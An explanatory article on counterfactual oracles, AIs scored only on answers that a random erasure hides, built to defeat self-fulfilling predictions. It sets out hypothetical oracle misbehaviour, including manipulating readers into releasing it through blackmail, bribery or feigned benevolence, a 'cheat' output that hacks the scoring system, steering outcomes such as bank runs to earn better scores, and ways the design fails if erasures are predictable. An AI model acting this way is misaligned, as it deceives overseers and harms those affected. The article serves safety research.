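# Counterfactual oracles: question-answering AIs built so that their answers cannot be chosen for their effects

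## What is an oracle AI, and how can an accurate answer do harm?

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI that is intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It might forecast a company's profit or estimate the chance that a bank will fail, but it cannot trade shares or move money. A counterfactual oracle is a proposed type of oracle that gives the answer that would be best in a situation where the answer has no influence, usually because a rare chance event has stopped anyone from reading it. The proposal responds to a problem that affects every oracle. People act on the answers they read, so an answer can change what it describes.

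The reference entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI safety, traces the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The hope is that an oracle would be safer because it can only answer questions, which gives it fewer ways to act, and because a person decides what to do with each answer. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the idea at length and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

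In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want developers to build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, as a safer alternative to AI agents that plan and act by themselves. They recognise that an election forecast could change the election's outcome. To prevent this, they propose having the system make its predictions for an imagined world in which it either does not exist or does not affect anything else.

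### Answers as a way to act

Much early work on oracles was about how to box the system so that it could reach the outside world only through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the box is perfect. The AI can still affect the world through its answers, and they think that is enough to cause trouble.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, a person asks a question, the oracle picks one output from a list, and the episode ends. At least one output on the list, labelled e, would eventually lead somebody to release the oracle, and release brings it the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises its reward therefore picks e. The model doesn't specify the text of e, but Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest it could involve feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or a series of ordinary-looking answers whose side effects make release more likely.

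They chose this assumption because it is pessimistic. Nobody knows how capable such systems will become or how easily they will manipulate their readers, and a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also be safe with a weaker one. Their evidence that readers are a weak point comes from informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade a supervisor to let it out. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often. A handful of informal games can't settle much about real systems, but they are evidence that a determined human gatekeeper is not enough security.

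The worry about escape depends on the oracle having a goal of its own that release would serve. If the oracle stands to gain only from being accurate, escape is much less of a concern. But another problem can arise, even without scheming or escape, when the true answer to a question depends on what the oracle replies.

### One bank, two accurate answers

A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the chance of what it predicts. Such a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) gives the example of an inflation forecast that pushes prices up by prompting people to spend their cash before it loses value. A prediction can also make its predicted outcome less likely. If forecasters call an election a near certainty, the favourite's supporters may stay at home, which makes the result closer.

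Suppose a bank's depositors read the oracle's forecasts. If the oracle announces a 5% chance of failure, they leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 5%. If the oracle announces 90%, they rush to withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 90%. If f(p) is the chance of failure after the oracle announces p, an answer is self-consistent, or a fixed point of f, when f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after the announcement. Both 5% and 90% are self-consistent, but 30% would not be if announcing it frightened enough depositors to make failure 45% likely.

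Both answers would pass any accuracy check an outsider could run. If the oracle gave a 90% forecast for each of a hundred such banks, about ninety would fail, and an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would conclude that the oracle was excellent. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that such a record can make it look as though the forecaster had no influence on events. So accuracy gives no basis for choosing between 5% and 90%, even though the choice will usually determine whether the bank survives.

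It would be easy to conclude that influence is the thing to get rid of. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, disagrees: people consult an oracle in order to be informed, and so to be moved, by what it tells them. What bothers him is the selection. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the reply. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 come true, announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 come true, and 0.8 works too, though only precariously. Whichever number the oracle reports, it has settled something about her company on grounds that her question never supplied. (Heitzig's remedy is to report a set of probabilities in place of a single number, by a rule laid down beforehand.)

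Social scientists debated this problem long before anyone applied it to machines. Oskar Morgenstern claimed in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can falsify itself. Robert Merton took up the problem in sociology in 1948. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, answered the impossibility claim with fixed-point theorems from topology. Suppose f(p) is the probability of an event once a forecast of p is published. Since f(p) is always between 0 and 1, its curve must meet the line f(p) = p somewhere if it has no jumps, and at that point the public forecast is correct. This proved that a correct forecast exists but didn't show how to find one. Seventy years later, Perdomo showed that a learning algorithm that sees only its own forecasts and the outcomes that followed can efficiently find forecasts that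 stay calibrated after publication. This works even if the public's reaction has jumps, as long as the forecaster may randomise.

### What a score for accuracy rewards

Training or paying a forecaster for accuracy requires a way to measure it. A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a score. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes that the chance is q gets the highest expected score by reporting q, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses two standard examples. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers minimise the negative of this score when they train language models to predict text. The quadratic score is the negative of the squared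 difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The quadratic rule shows most clearly what goes wrong. If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is largest when q is one half and vanishes when q is 0 or 1. For tomorrow's eclipse or last year's rainfall the forecaster has no hold on q, so the only thing left to do is shrink the error, and the way to do that is to be honest. This is why proper scoring rules work. But if the forecast is performative, then q is f(p), and the loss becomes

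(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

When a forecaster's report can affect the outcome, the forecaster can lower its loss either by predicting accurately or by making the outcome easier to predict.

In the bank example, the error is zero at both self-consistent answers, so the loss is only the remaining uncertainty, which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% answer and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the 90% answer. Between those two, an oracle that minimises its loss announces 5%. This is lucky for the depositors, because the loss doesn't include the harm of a bank failure. If the bank were slightly weaker, so that the lower self-consistent answer was 20% instead of 5%, that answer's loss would be 0.16. The oracle would then announce 90%, and the bank would probably fail.

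In practice the best-scoring report is usually not self-consistent at all. Oesterheld and colleagues describe another bank, with a full reaction curve,

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

whose self-consistent answers are 10%, 60% and 90%. Put this curve into the quadratic loss, and 10% and 90% tie at 0.09. Neither is the best report, though. The lowest loss, 0.054, belongs to an announcement of 100%, after which the run on the bank happens with probability 94.6%. An oracle with no aim except a good score would announce a certain run, be off by about five percentage points, and have brought about most of the danger itself. The same bank had a 10% answer that would have been exactly right.

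A single self-consistent answer doesn't remove the incentive either. Chan studies forecasts that move the true chance part of the way towards the number reported. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the oracle reports 70%, and any other report moves the chance a fifth of the way from 70% towards that report. Only 70% is self-consistent, but by Chan's formula the report with the best expected quadratic score is about 76.7%, which raises the true chance to about 71.3%. The oracle exaggerates because doing so makes the event slightly more predictable, and the gain in score outweighs the loss from the error. Chan also considers auditing the forecaster and fining it for misreporting. Heavier fines bring the report closer to the truth, but Chan says it is unclear how one would fine an algorithm.

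A better scoring rule can partly fix this. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is not too steep, a suitable rule brings the best report as close as one likes to a self-consistent answer. However, such a rule penalises a small error near one probability exponentially more than the same error near another. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can do it. Even where the fix works, the selection problem remains, because when there are several self-consistent answers, their rule still favours either the highest or the lowest.

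Requiring a forecast only to be self-consistent, and ignoring its score, also has a defect. Suppose that announcing any probability for an event makes that probability correct. Then 0%, 50% and 100% are all perfectly calibrated answers, but 50% is no use to anyone because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, while the other two leave no uncertainty. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can pass every calibration test and still have the largest squared error that any forecast in the comparison could have produced.

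### Armstrong's model of self-confirming predictions

Stuart Armstrong, an author of both *Thinking inside the box* and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a small numerical model in 2019 that puts these incentives side by side. The oracle outputs a prediction x between −5 and 5. An outcome y follows, and the loss is (x − y)². The outcome depends on the prediction: it is normally distributed around an average f(x), with a standard deviation g(x) that also varies with x. For x up to −1 the average is 2x + 2, between −1 and 1 it is x + 1, and above 1 it follows a parabola that rises and then bends down. The expected loss has the same two parts as before, the error and the uncertainty:

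(x − f(x))² + g(x)².

| Prediction x | Average outcome f(x) | Standard deviation g(x) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 (self-consistent) | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (self-consistent) | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Armstrong also added a narrow spot around x = 2.5 where the loss drops to zero. This spot represents cheating, meaning an output that hacks the scoring system or tricks the people who run it.

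Suppose y is an economy's yearly growth in per cent. Apart from the cheat, the oracle scores best by predicting −2.5, which always causes the economy to shrink by 3%. If it predicted 4, growth would average 4% and the prediction would be correct on average, but growth would vary so much that the expected loss would be 64 times as large.

The loss depends only on the gap between x and y, so there is no limit to how much harm an answer can do. If −3 stood for a famine instead of a recession, the loss at −2.5 would still be 0.25, and no amount of suffering would make the oracle switch to another answer. The most predictable outcome would only by coincidence be one that people want.

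Armstrong ran several simple oracles on the model. One ignored its own influence and predicted the average of all past outcomes. In a thousand runs it settled on 4 about 69% of the time and got stuck at the lower limit of −5 in the rest, for a loss of 16 or 9. An oracle that ignores its influence still affects the outcome, and its final answer depends on which answers happen to attract it. Another oracle tried all 101 predictions in steps of a tenth, kept whichever had done best, and so found the cheat at 2.5 and stayed there. When Armstrong allowed only the eleven whole numbers, the oracle never found the cheat and settled on −2 or −3 about equally often.

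The cheat at 2.5 connects the two worries. An oracle with its own goals may manipulate its readers to serve them. An oracle that gains only from accuracy lacks that motive, and most of the harm it can do comes from choosing among answers, as with the bank. But if deceiving somebody would produce a perfect score, it too has a reason to deceive. With enough possible outputs and enough skill at searching them, it can end up behaving the same way as an oracle with its own goals.

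### Causal graphs, noise and the do-operator

Proposals for removing these incentives have to distinguish what an answer causes from what it is only correlated with, so they use terms from causal inference. A causal graph is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph for the bank has three variables: the state of its books, the oracle's answer, and whether the bank fails. Arrows run from the books to the answer, because the oracle studies them, and from the books to failure, because bad loans cause banks to fail. If depositors read the forecast, an arrow also runs from the answer to failure. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) defines performativity as the effect this last arrow represents, a direct causal effect of the prediction on the outcome.

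Exogenous noise is randomness that nothing in the graph causes. The usual assumption is that separate sources of noise are independent of one another. Examples might include the chance illnesses and errands that change how many depositors turn up on a given morning, or a coin toss that decides whether anyone gets to read the oracle's answer. The coin toss is independent of the bank, so its result is no evidence about the bank's books.

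The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator distinguishes seeing a value from setting it. Suppose 10% of banks have bad books, and 50% of those banks fail, compared with 2% of the sound ones. The oracle answers "high risk" for exactly the banks with bad books, and for now, nobody reads its answers. Among the banks with a high-risk answer, 50% fail. If somebody instead picks a bank at random and writes "high risk" on its file, that bank fails with probability 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%. In symbols, P(failure | answer = high) is 0.5, while P(failure | do(answer = high)) is 0.068.

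The operator deletes every arrow that points into the variable it sets. With the arrow from the books to the answer gone, the answer is no evidence about the books. The arrows leading out of the variable remain, so if depositors start to read the forecasts and panic at this one, the 6.8% goes up, and the announcement alone causes the increase.

The reaction curve f(p) in the earlier examples is best read in this sense, as the chance of failure given do(answer = p). Heitzig makes the same recommendation for an oracle that models its own reports as products of things like its parameters. Otherwise, an oracle considering an answer of 90% might reason that it would give that answer only about an unsound bank, and so count its own hypothetical answer as evidence that the bank is unsound. The do() reading leaves only the answer's causal effect on failure, and a counterfactual oracle is scored only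 when chance has removed that effect.

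## How does a counterfactual oracle work?

An early version of the idea came from a commenter in an online discussion of oracle AI, who could not see why self-fulfilling answers should be a hard problem. The commenter suggested that the oracle could predict what would happen if it immediately printed a blank page, and report that prediction. The commenter admitted that some of these answers would be wrong, because people react to what they read. The oracle could also make a second prediction that took its own involvement into account. It would not report this one, but if the two predictions differed by more than some threshold, it would add a warning that the reader's reaction might make the answer inaccurate.

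Forecasting as if the page were blank removes the loop between the answer and the outcome. An oracle that forecasts the bank's future no longer has to consider how depositors will respond to 5% or to 90%, because in the world it is describing they see neither number. But the suggestion doesn't include a way to get a real system to follow the rule. A learning system improves by comparing its answers with what happened, and if people read every answer, it learns only from cases where the page was not blank. The obvious fix is to make the page blank now and then. Another participant in the discussion mentioned a proposal of this kind, which was to ask for a prediction that would be accurate if a random event caused people to discard it.

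### One round with Alice and Eve

Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (an early version of *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*), turned the idea into a complete procedure. He treats manipulation as a problem in cryptography. Alice puts questions to a boxed oracle, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees whatever Alice sees. The oracle gets the highest possible reward if Eve learns a secret key, K. K represents the argument that would talk Alice into opening the box, and Eve the person Alice would become after hearing it. A design passes if the oracle has nothing to gain by putting K in its answer, which can be checked without knowing how persuadable people are.

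Alice begins by specifying a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year. If she wants the probability of an event, she sets F to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, because the average value of F is then the event's probability. She must define F completely, including where a machine will look up its value, because nobody will be available to interpret a vague question in the rounds that earn a reward. Armstrong considers letting Alice enter the value herself, but he thinks this would take great discipline, because she would have to do it dispassionately and without knowing the oracle's prediction.

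The oracle then outputs a number o, which is stored inside the box. The design relies on the box to keep o from getting out in any unintended way.

Next, a chance event determines whether anyone will read o. This erasure event, E, has a low probability. The designers leave it to chance because the oracle must be unable to influence or predict it.

In most rounds, E does not happen. The oracle immediately gets a reward of zero, and its episode ends before Alice sees o. Her reading the answer at this point is the intended channel, the only route by which the designers want it to affect the world. Eve also sees o. If it contains K, she learns the key, but too late for the oracle to gain anything.

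This step needs the shutdown to be real, so that nothing that happens after Alice reads the answer can affect the oracle's reward. It also needs an oracle that maximizes reward only within the current episode. An oracle with a longer horizon could put K in every answer, since Alice would eventually read one and the oracle could collect the reward in a later episode. The design rules this out by assumption. People can write a reward function that stops at the end of the episode and train the oracle one episode at a time, but this may not produce a system with such a short horizon.

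When E happens, nobody reads o and the oracle has no further contact with the outside. An automatic system inside the box keeps o until the value of F is known, calculates the score, gives the oracle that score as its reward and ends the episode. If the question was about next year's profit, this takes a year. Alice should not ask an oracle the same question again in the meantime, because what she does after an erasure is part of the world the oracle is forecasting.

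Only the scoring system receives an erased answer, so the design assumes that no answer can corrupt it. If some string of digits made the scoring system record a perfect result whatever the value of F, the oracle would output that string in every round, including those when Alice reads it.

### Why the best answer is the honest one

Let I_E be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be a proper scoring rule. The reward is

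R = I_E · S(F, o).

Rounds in which Alice reads the answer contribute nothing to this. If 𝔼 stands for an average, the expected reward for outputting o is

P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E].

The oracle must choose its answer o before it can know which kind of round it is in. Only erased rounds give a reward, so it chooses the answer that does best in those rounds. P(E) multiplies the expected reward of every answer equally, so an erasure chance of one in a thousand leads to the same best answer as a chance of one in two, although training takes longer when rewards are rarer.

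The next step uses the erasure itself. If nobody has read o, then F can't depend on it, and in particular 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o. With the quadratic score this gives

𝔼[−(F − o)² | E] = −(𝔼(F | E) − o)² − Var(F | E).

These are the forecaster's error and the event's uncertainty again, but this time the uncertainty stays the same whatever the oracle outputs. All it can do is reduce the error, which vanishes at

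o = 𝔼(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

Other proper scoring rules lead to the same place. Armstrong gives a whole family of them, one for each strictly convex differentiable function g:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o).

With g(o) = o² this comes to 2oF − o², which is the quadratic score plus F². Under erasure the extra F² makes no difference, because the oracle has no influence on F. If people read the answer, the two scores would reward different kinds of steering. An honest forecaster's expected score under 2oF − o² is the square of the expected profit, so an oracle could gain by giving answers that raise profits. Under the plain quadratic score, it could gain by making profits more predictable. Erasure removes both incentives, so the designers don't have to work out which kind of steering their scoring rule rewards.

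The choice of scoring rule matters when the oracle picks its own target. Suppose Alice asks who is most likely to win an election, and with what probability. Three candidates have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. The oracle names one and gives a probability o, and F is 1 if that candidate wins. Under the plain quadratic score, an honest report on a candidate with chance p has an expected score of −p(1 − p), or −0.24 for the favourite and −0.09 for the outsider. The oracle would name the outsider, because it can be more certain of his result. Armstrong's remedy is to use a g that increases with o, because the expected score of an honest report is then g(p). With g(o) = o², the expected score is 0.36 for the favourite and 0.01 for the outsider, so the oracle names the favourite.

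One erasure event can cover any number of questions. The reward is then I_E times the sum of the separate scores, and the same argument applies to each answer. The answers can also be as long as Alice likes, because the counterfactual oracle's safety doesn't depend on how much it can transmit. By contrast, a second design in Armstrong's paper makes the oracle pick from a short list so that it cannot fit K into its answer, and every extra option adds to the risk.

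*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the same mechanism with causal graphs. In an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the system has a reason to choose answers that steer events. In the counterfactual design, somebody flips a biased coin after submitting the question. If it lands heads, people read the answer but the reward is zero regardless, which cuts the arrows into the reward. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, which cuts the arrow from the answer to the world. In both cases, the oracle cannot increase its reward by using its answer to influence the world.

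In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) show both cases in one diagram, called a twin network. It contains two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't, and the reward depends only on the second. The answer still affects the real world, but those effects can't influence the reward. They expect the same approach to help with incentive problems in many other settings. Diagrams like these assume that the oracle reasons flawlessly and considers only what its answer causes, and *Part I* lists both assumptions among its limitations.

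Suppose the bank whose self-consistent forecasts were 10%, 60% and 90% has a 30% chance of failing when depositors see no forecast. A counterfactual oracle answers 30%. If Alice publishes that figure, the real chance becomes 24.6%, according to the bank's reaction curve. The published forecast is then about five points too high, and it has changed the bank's prospects, but the oracle didn't choose it for that effect. Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world as soon as somebody reads it.

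### The 26 companies

Armstrong trained a small counterfactual oracle to demonstrate the design. It had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, one for each letter of the alphabet. In the 2017 version, expected profits fall by one from each company to the next, from 23 to −2, and actual profits vary around them with a standard deviation of 1. In the 2018 revision, expected profits run from 25 down to 0. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. In each episode it predicted the profit of one random company, and it learned only from episodes in which an erasure had hidden its prediction.

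When people did read a prediction, it partly fulfilled itself. A company that would otherwise have made a profit of c made

0.7c + 0.6o

after the oracle had predicted o. Suppose c is 6. A well-trained counterfactual oracle predicts 6, since that is what the company earns if nobody reads the prediction. If people do read it, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Armstrong remarks that the oracle can never predict the final profit correctly once its prediction is known, except when the profit is 0. That is true of an oracle that reports the erased-world figure, but a correct public prediction does exist. It solves o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives 10.5.

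An oracle that learned from the published rounds would approach 10.5. After predicting 6 and seeing an outcome of 7.8, it would predict 7.8, and the outcome would be 8.88. It would then predict 8.88, the outcome would be about 9.5, and so on. The counterfactual oracle never sees the 7.8, or at least never learns from it, so it keeps predicting 6.

Armstrong plotted the error on erased answers and the error on read answers over the course of training. The error on read answers is smaller at first, because even a bad prediction pulls the outcome towards itself. A network that began by predicting 0 for every company would miss by c if nobody read the prediction and by only 0.7c if somebody did. With training, the error on erased answers falls until only the random variation in profits is left. The error on read answers also falls, but it stops falling while the predictions are still systematically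 off. Once the oracle has learned a company's baseline c, its published prediction misses by 0.3c on average, which is the gap between 6 and 7.8 in the example, and more training doesn't reduce this gap. The average squared gap over the 26 companies is about 15 with the 2017 figures and about 19.1 with the revision's baselines.

An auditor therefore has to judge a counterfactual oracle by the answers that nobody read. For every profitable company, the published prediction is 23% below the average outcome. An auditor who compared published predictions with profits would conclude that the oracle was badly biased, even though it was working as its designers intended. The forecasts of the oracle that steered banks towards failure, by contrast, matched the outcomes almost perfectly.

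The experiment is weak evidence for safety, because a network of this size has no representation of readers and couldn't have manipulated them under any reward scheme. It does confirm that the network can learn the right answer from the erased rounds alone, and it measures the gap that publication creates.

Armstrong's 2019 numerical model is a slightly harder test, because it includes an output, 2.5, that lets an oracle cheat. He ran a counterfactual oracle on it alongside the others. Each turn had a one in ten chance of an erasure, which replaced the public number with 0 whatever the oracle had predicted. The outcome in erased turns averaged 1. The oracle used the same crude averaging as the one that had settled on 4 or got stuck at −5, but it averaged only the outcomes of erased turns, and it quickly settled on 1. Cheating didn't help it, because cheating only worked if the public saw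 2.5, and in erased turns the public saw 0.

The 0 in this model represents the blank page, and the oracle's answer depends on it. If Armstrong had replaced erased predictions with 4, the outcomes would have averaged 4 and the oracle would have learned to predict that. In real use, too, the forecast depends on what people do when they don't receive the answer.

### A version without rewards

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the design needed a reward function, or whether a system that predicts the next item in a sequence would do. Armstrong (2019) answered in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a sequence predictor is enough.

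The predictor receives a series of observations and has to predict the next one. Call its history so far h, its prediction p and the next observation x. On some occasions an erasure prevents anyone from seeing p, and the predictor then finds a special message, e, at the end of its history. Its task is always to give the best prediction of x for the history h followed by e, including on the occasions when no erasure takes place. For this to work, x must not depend on p once the erasure has happened:

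P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′)

for any two predictions p and p′. This is the same independence that the reward version relied on, and it fails in the same way, if information about the prediction leaks out of the box.

Without e, the same system would look for a self-consistent prediction. Armstrong points out that we have no idea what such a prediction might be unless we understand the structure of the world very well. The prediction with e is much easier to interpret because it is what would have been observed if nobody had seen the prediction, and that definition is not circular.

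He also suggests having the predictor answer both ways and comparing the results to measure how manipulative a prediction could be. For the company with a baseline profit of 6, the two answers would be 6 and 10.5, which clearly suggests that publication matters. This is close to the commenter's idea of printing a warning when two forecasts differ. However, the answer without e may have several self-consistent values, and the size of the gap will depend on which one the predictor settles on, even if nobody publishes that answer.

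The message isn't strictly necessary either. If the oracle has a causal model of the world, it can work out its best prediction conditional on an erasure without anyone telling it that one has happened. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer, so people can read every real answer. But the answers are only as good as the model's predictions about a world in which nobody reads them, and no real erasures test those predictions.

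Armstrong extends the method from oracles to AIs that act. The designers name a variable b that the AI must not exploit, such as whether somebody presses a shutdown button, and a default action â. The AI then gives each action a the value

Σ P(b = β | â) · 𝔼[S | b = β, a],

where the sum runs over the possible values β of b. The probabilities of those values come from the default action, and only the scores come from the action under consideration. The AI therefore gets no credit for changing how likely the button is to be pressed, but it does get credit for everything it achieves by other routes. A counterfactual oracle is the special case in which b is whether people read the prediction.

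### The same design as supervised learning

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) translates the design into standard machine learning terms. In supervised learning, developers give a model an input, compare its output with the correct answer, called the label, and adjust the model to reduce the difference, or loss. Alice's question is the input, the eventual value of F is the label, and the scoring rule is the loss with its sign reversed. The learning is online, meaning it continues while the system is in use. An erasure means that the current episode was randomly selected for training.

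On this reading, the oracle gives one answer to each question, and the developers adjust it using only those answers that could not have affected their own labels. It does not need any special ability to imagine hypothetical situations. The protection against self-confirming predictions comes from what Dai calls independent labelling, the rule that the oracle's output must not causally influence the label. He thinks people usually take this for granted in supervised learning. They often can, for example when the task is to recognise objects in photographs, because the model's output does not affect what a photograph shows.

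According to Everitt and colleagues, a system with independent labels keeps behaving after deployment as if its answers did not affect the outcome, even if they do. They also describe how this protection can fail. The developers of an online service that predicts share prices might collect each label after customers have traded on the prediction, so that each prediction influences its own label. This could happen without any change to the program if the developers collected data in the most convenient way, by letting customers see every prediction and recording what happens next.

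The translation also shows that people don't need to be kept from reading the question. They may even produce the label themselves, as long as they haven't seen the oracle's output. For example, a panel of doctors could supply the diagnosis that a medical oracle has to match, if the oracle's own diagnosis stayed hidden until they had finished. Armstrong worried that Alice might lack this discipline, but ordinary blinding, as in a clinical trial, would provide much of it.

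Online learning has a different purpose, which is to let the oracle eventually adjust to changes in the world. A model trained once on old data will gradually become less accurate as the world changes. Dai warns that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly, and possibly in a malign way, while it was still adjusting.

Dai is less confident than Armstrong about the design as a whole. He lists several dangers it leaves open, and thinks it is wrong or misleading for Armstrong's paper to call its oracles both safe and useful. He first argued that the scorer would be secure because it only measures the distance between an output and a label. Alex Turner, a commenter, replied that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so making it hard to hack amounts to boxing the oracle again. Dai then changed his mind. He now thought training would have to produce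 an oracle that treats the label as beyond its influence, even if it could in fact break out and change the label, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

The translation also helps here because it separates what the developers reward from what the resulting system tries to do. The derivation of o = 𝔼(F | E) is about the reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses a related condition on training, consequence-invariance, under which the effects of deployed answers provide no direct signal for selecting one model over another.

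Dai's random choice of training episodes draws on *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, in which Christiano describes the same arrangement for AI systems that learn from human evaluators. Developers normally collect and label their data, train a system on it, and then deploy the system. The system can fail if the cases it meets in use differ from the training data, or if the training data contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Christiano proposes labeling a random subset of the real cases, chosen only after the system has responded to them. Since any case might be chosen for training, the cases the system learns from can't differ noticeably from the cases people rely on. He argues that a system that behaves well on the training cases must therefore behave well on the rest. He doubts that anyone will need cryptographic random numbers for this in practice, and values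 the scheme mainly as a nearly watertight solution for extreme situations that adds little overhead.

The guarantee is about averages, so it offers less protection against rare disasters. If chance erases one answer in a hundred, a fault that shows up once in a million questions will reach readers ninety-nine times for every time it appears in training. The guarantee also holds only as long as the system cannot predict which answers will be erased. An oracle that could tell beforehand that people would read a particular answer would expect a reward of zero whatever the answer contained, so the scoring rule would give it no reason to be accurate.

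## Why is noise used to cut the answer off from its effects?

The noise in a counterfactual oracle is a coin flip that determines whether anybody reads the answer. It adds no randomness to the answer itself. When the oracle gives a bank a 30% chance of failing, it has computed that figure from everything it knows about the bank, and 30% is the chance of failure if the coin flip leaves the figure unread.

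The essay *Underspecification of Oracle AI* examines the different policies an oracle might learn from the same historical data. It starts by distinguishing factual oracles, which predict what will happen in the real world, from counterfactual oracles, which predict what would happen in some other world. Both kinds can be equally careful and well informed.

Noise can enter the imagined situation in two ways. With *random erasure*, as in Armstrong's design, noise determines whether people read the answer. With a *noise-written answer*, people do read a text, and the oracle makes its forecast as if noise had produced that text. The text can still frighten or reassure its readers, but it isn't evidence about the facts that would normally lead the oracle to write it, about the oracle itself, or about the answers that copies of the oracle give elsewhere.

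In the example of the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, depositors see no forecast under random erasure, and the bank fails with probability 30%. If they instead see a "90%" written by noise, many of them withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 90%. That probability includes the effect of the run on the bank, but the announcement isn't evidence that the books are bad, because noise wrote it. Random erasure therefore gives a single probability of failure, while noise-written answers give one for each possible announcement, and somebody still has to decide which announcement to make.

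### Why the erasure has to be random

Alice uses a coin to decide which answers to read because, if she chose them herself, her reasons might be related to the questions.

Suppose Alice asks about 1,000 banks, and the oracle has no access to their books. As before, 10% have bad books and fail half the time, while the sound ones fail 2% of the time. Alice hears rumours about 80 of the 100 bad banks and none of the sound ones, and she reads a forecast only if she has heard a rumour about that bank. (This example ignores the effect of her reading it.) The 920 unread forecasts cover 20 bad banks and 900 sound ones, of which about 28 fail in total. An oracle that learns from the unread forecasts will therefore answer 3%, even for the banks whose forecasts Alice reads, which fail 50% of the time.

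If a coin had chosen the unread forecasts, the oracle would have learned to answer 6.8%, the true rate for all the banks. That figure wouldn't account for the rumours, but Alice could adjust it for what she had heard. With her own selection rule, the figure leaves out most of the bad banks, and she sees it only when she is asking about a bad bank.

A fixed schedule, such as erasing every tenth answer, would avoid this bias, but the oracle could work out the schedule and would then have no reason to be accurate the other nine times. The oracle must also be unable to influence the erasure, or it could cause one whenever it expected a good score.

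Medical researchers randomise for much the same reason. Doctors tend to give a strong drug to their sickest patients, so the patients who take it may die more often than the others even if the drug helps. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug by coin toss. The toss has no connection with how sick anyone is, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance.

Random erasure is like a randomized trial in which the treatment is letting people read the answer. A counterfactual oracle learns only from the untreated group, the rounds in which its answer was erased, but its developers can compare both groups, as researchers in a trial would. For Armstrong's fictional company with a baseline profit of 6, profit averages 6 in erased rounds and 7.8 in published rounds, so publishing a prediction of 6 raises profit by 1.8 on average.

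Writing an answer with noise is more like randomising the dose in a trial. In practice, one can use the same idea to test whether a prediction system is affecting its own future data, by adding a small random amount to each published prediction and checking whether later predictions move with it.

Armstrong's 26 companies show why the random amount is necessary. Publishing a prediction of o turns a baseline profit of c into 0.7c + 0.6o. A well-trained oracle predicts c, so profits come out at 1.3c on average. Across the companies, each extra unit of predicted profit therefore goes with 1.3 extra units of actual profit. But raising a prediction by 1 raises the profit by only 0.6. The other 0.7 appears because the oracle predicts higher profits for companies with higher baseline profits.

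Now add a random amount n to each published prediction. The average profit becomes

0.7c + 0.6(c + n) = 1.3c + 0.6n.

Since n has nothing to do with c, comparing profits with n alone gives 0.6, which is the true effect of the prediction.

### Why "the answer is x" is the wrong premise

The oracle has to assume that noise wrote the answer people read, which is almost never true. A text is strong evidence about where it came from, so having the oracle assume only that people read a certain text, x, would not leave the source of x open, though it might seem simpler.

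Suppose answers are 20 bits long, which allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different ones. Once in 1,000 times, noise replaces the oracle's answer with 20 random bits. Otherwise the answer goes through, and the oracle would give the particular answer x for its own reasons with probability 1 in 1,000. The probabilities of the two ways in which x could reach a reader are

oracle produced x: 0.999 × 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

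noise produced x: 0.001 × 1/1,048,576, or about 1 in 1,000,000,000.

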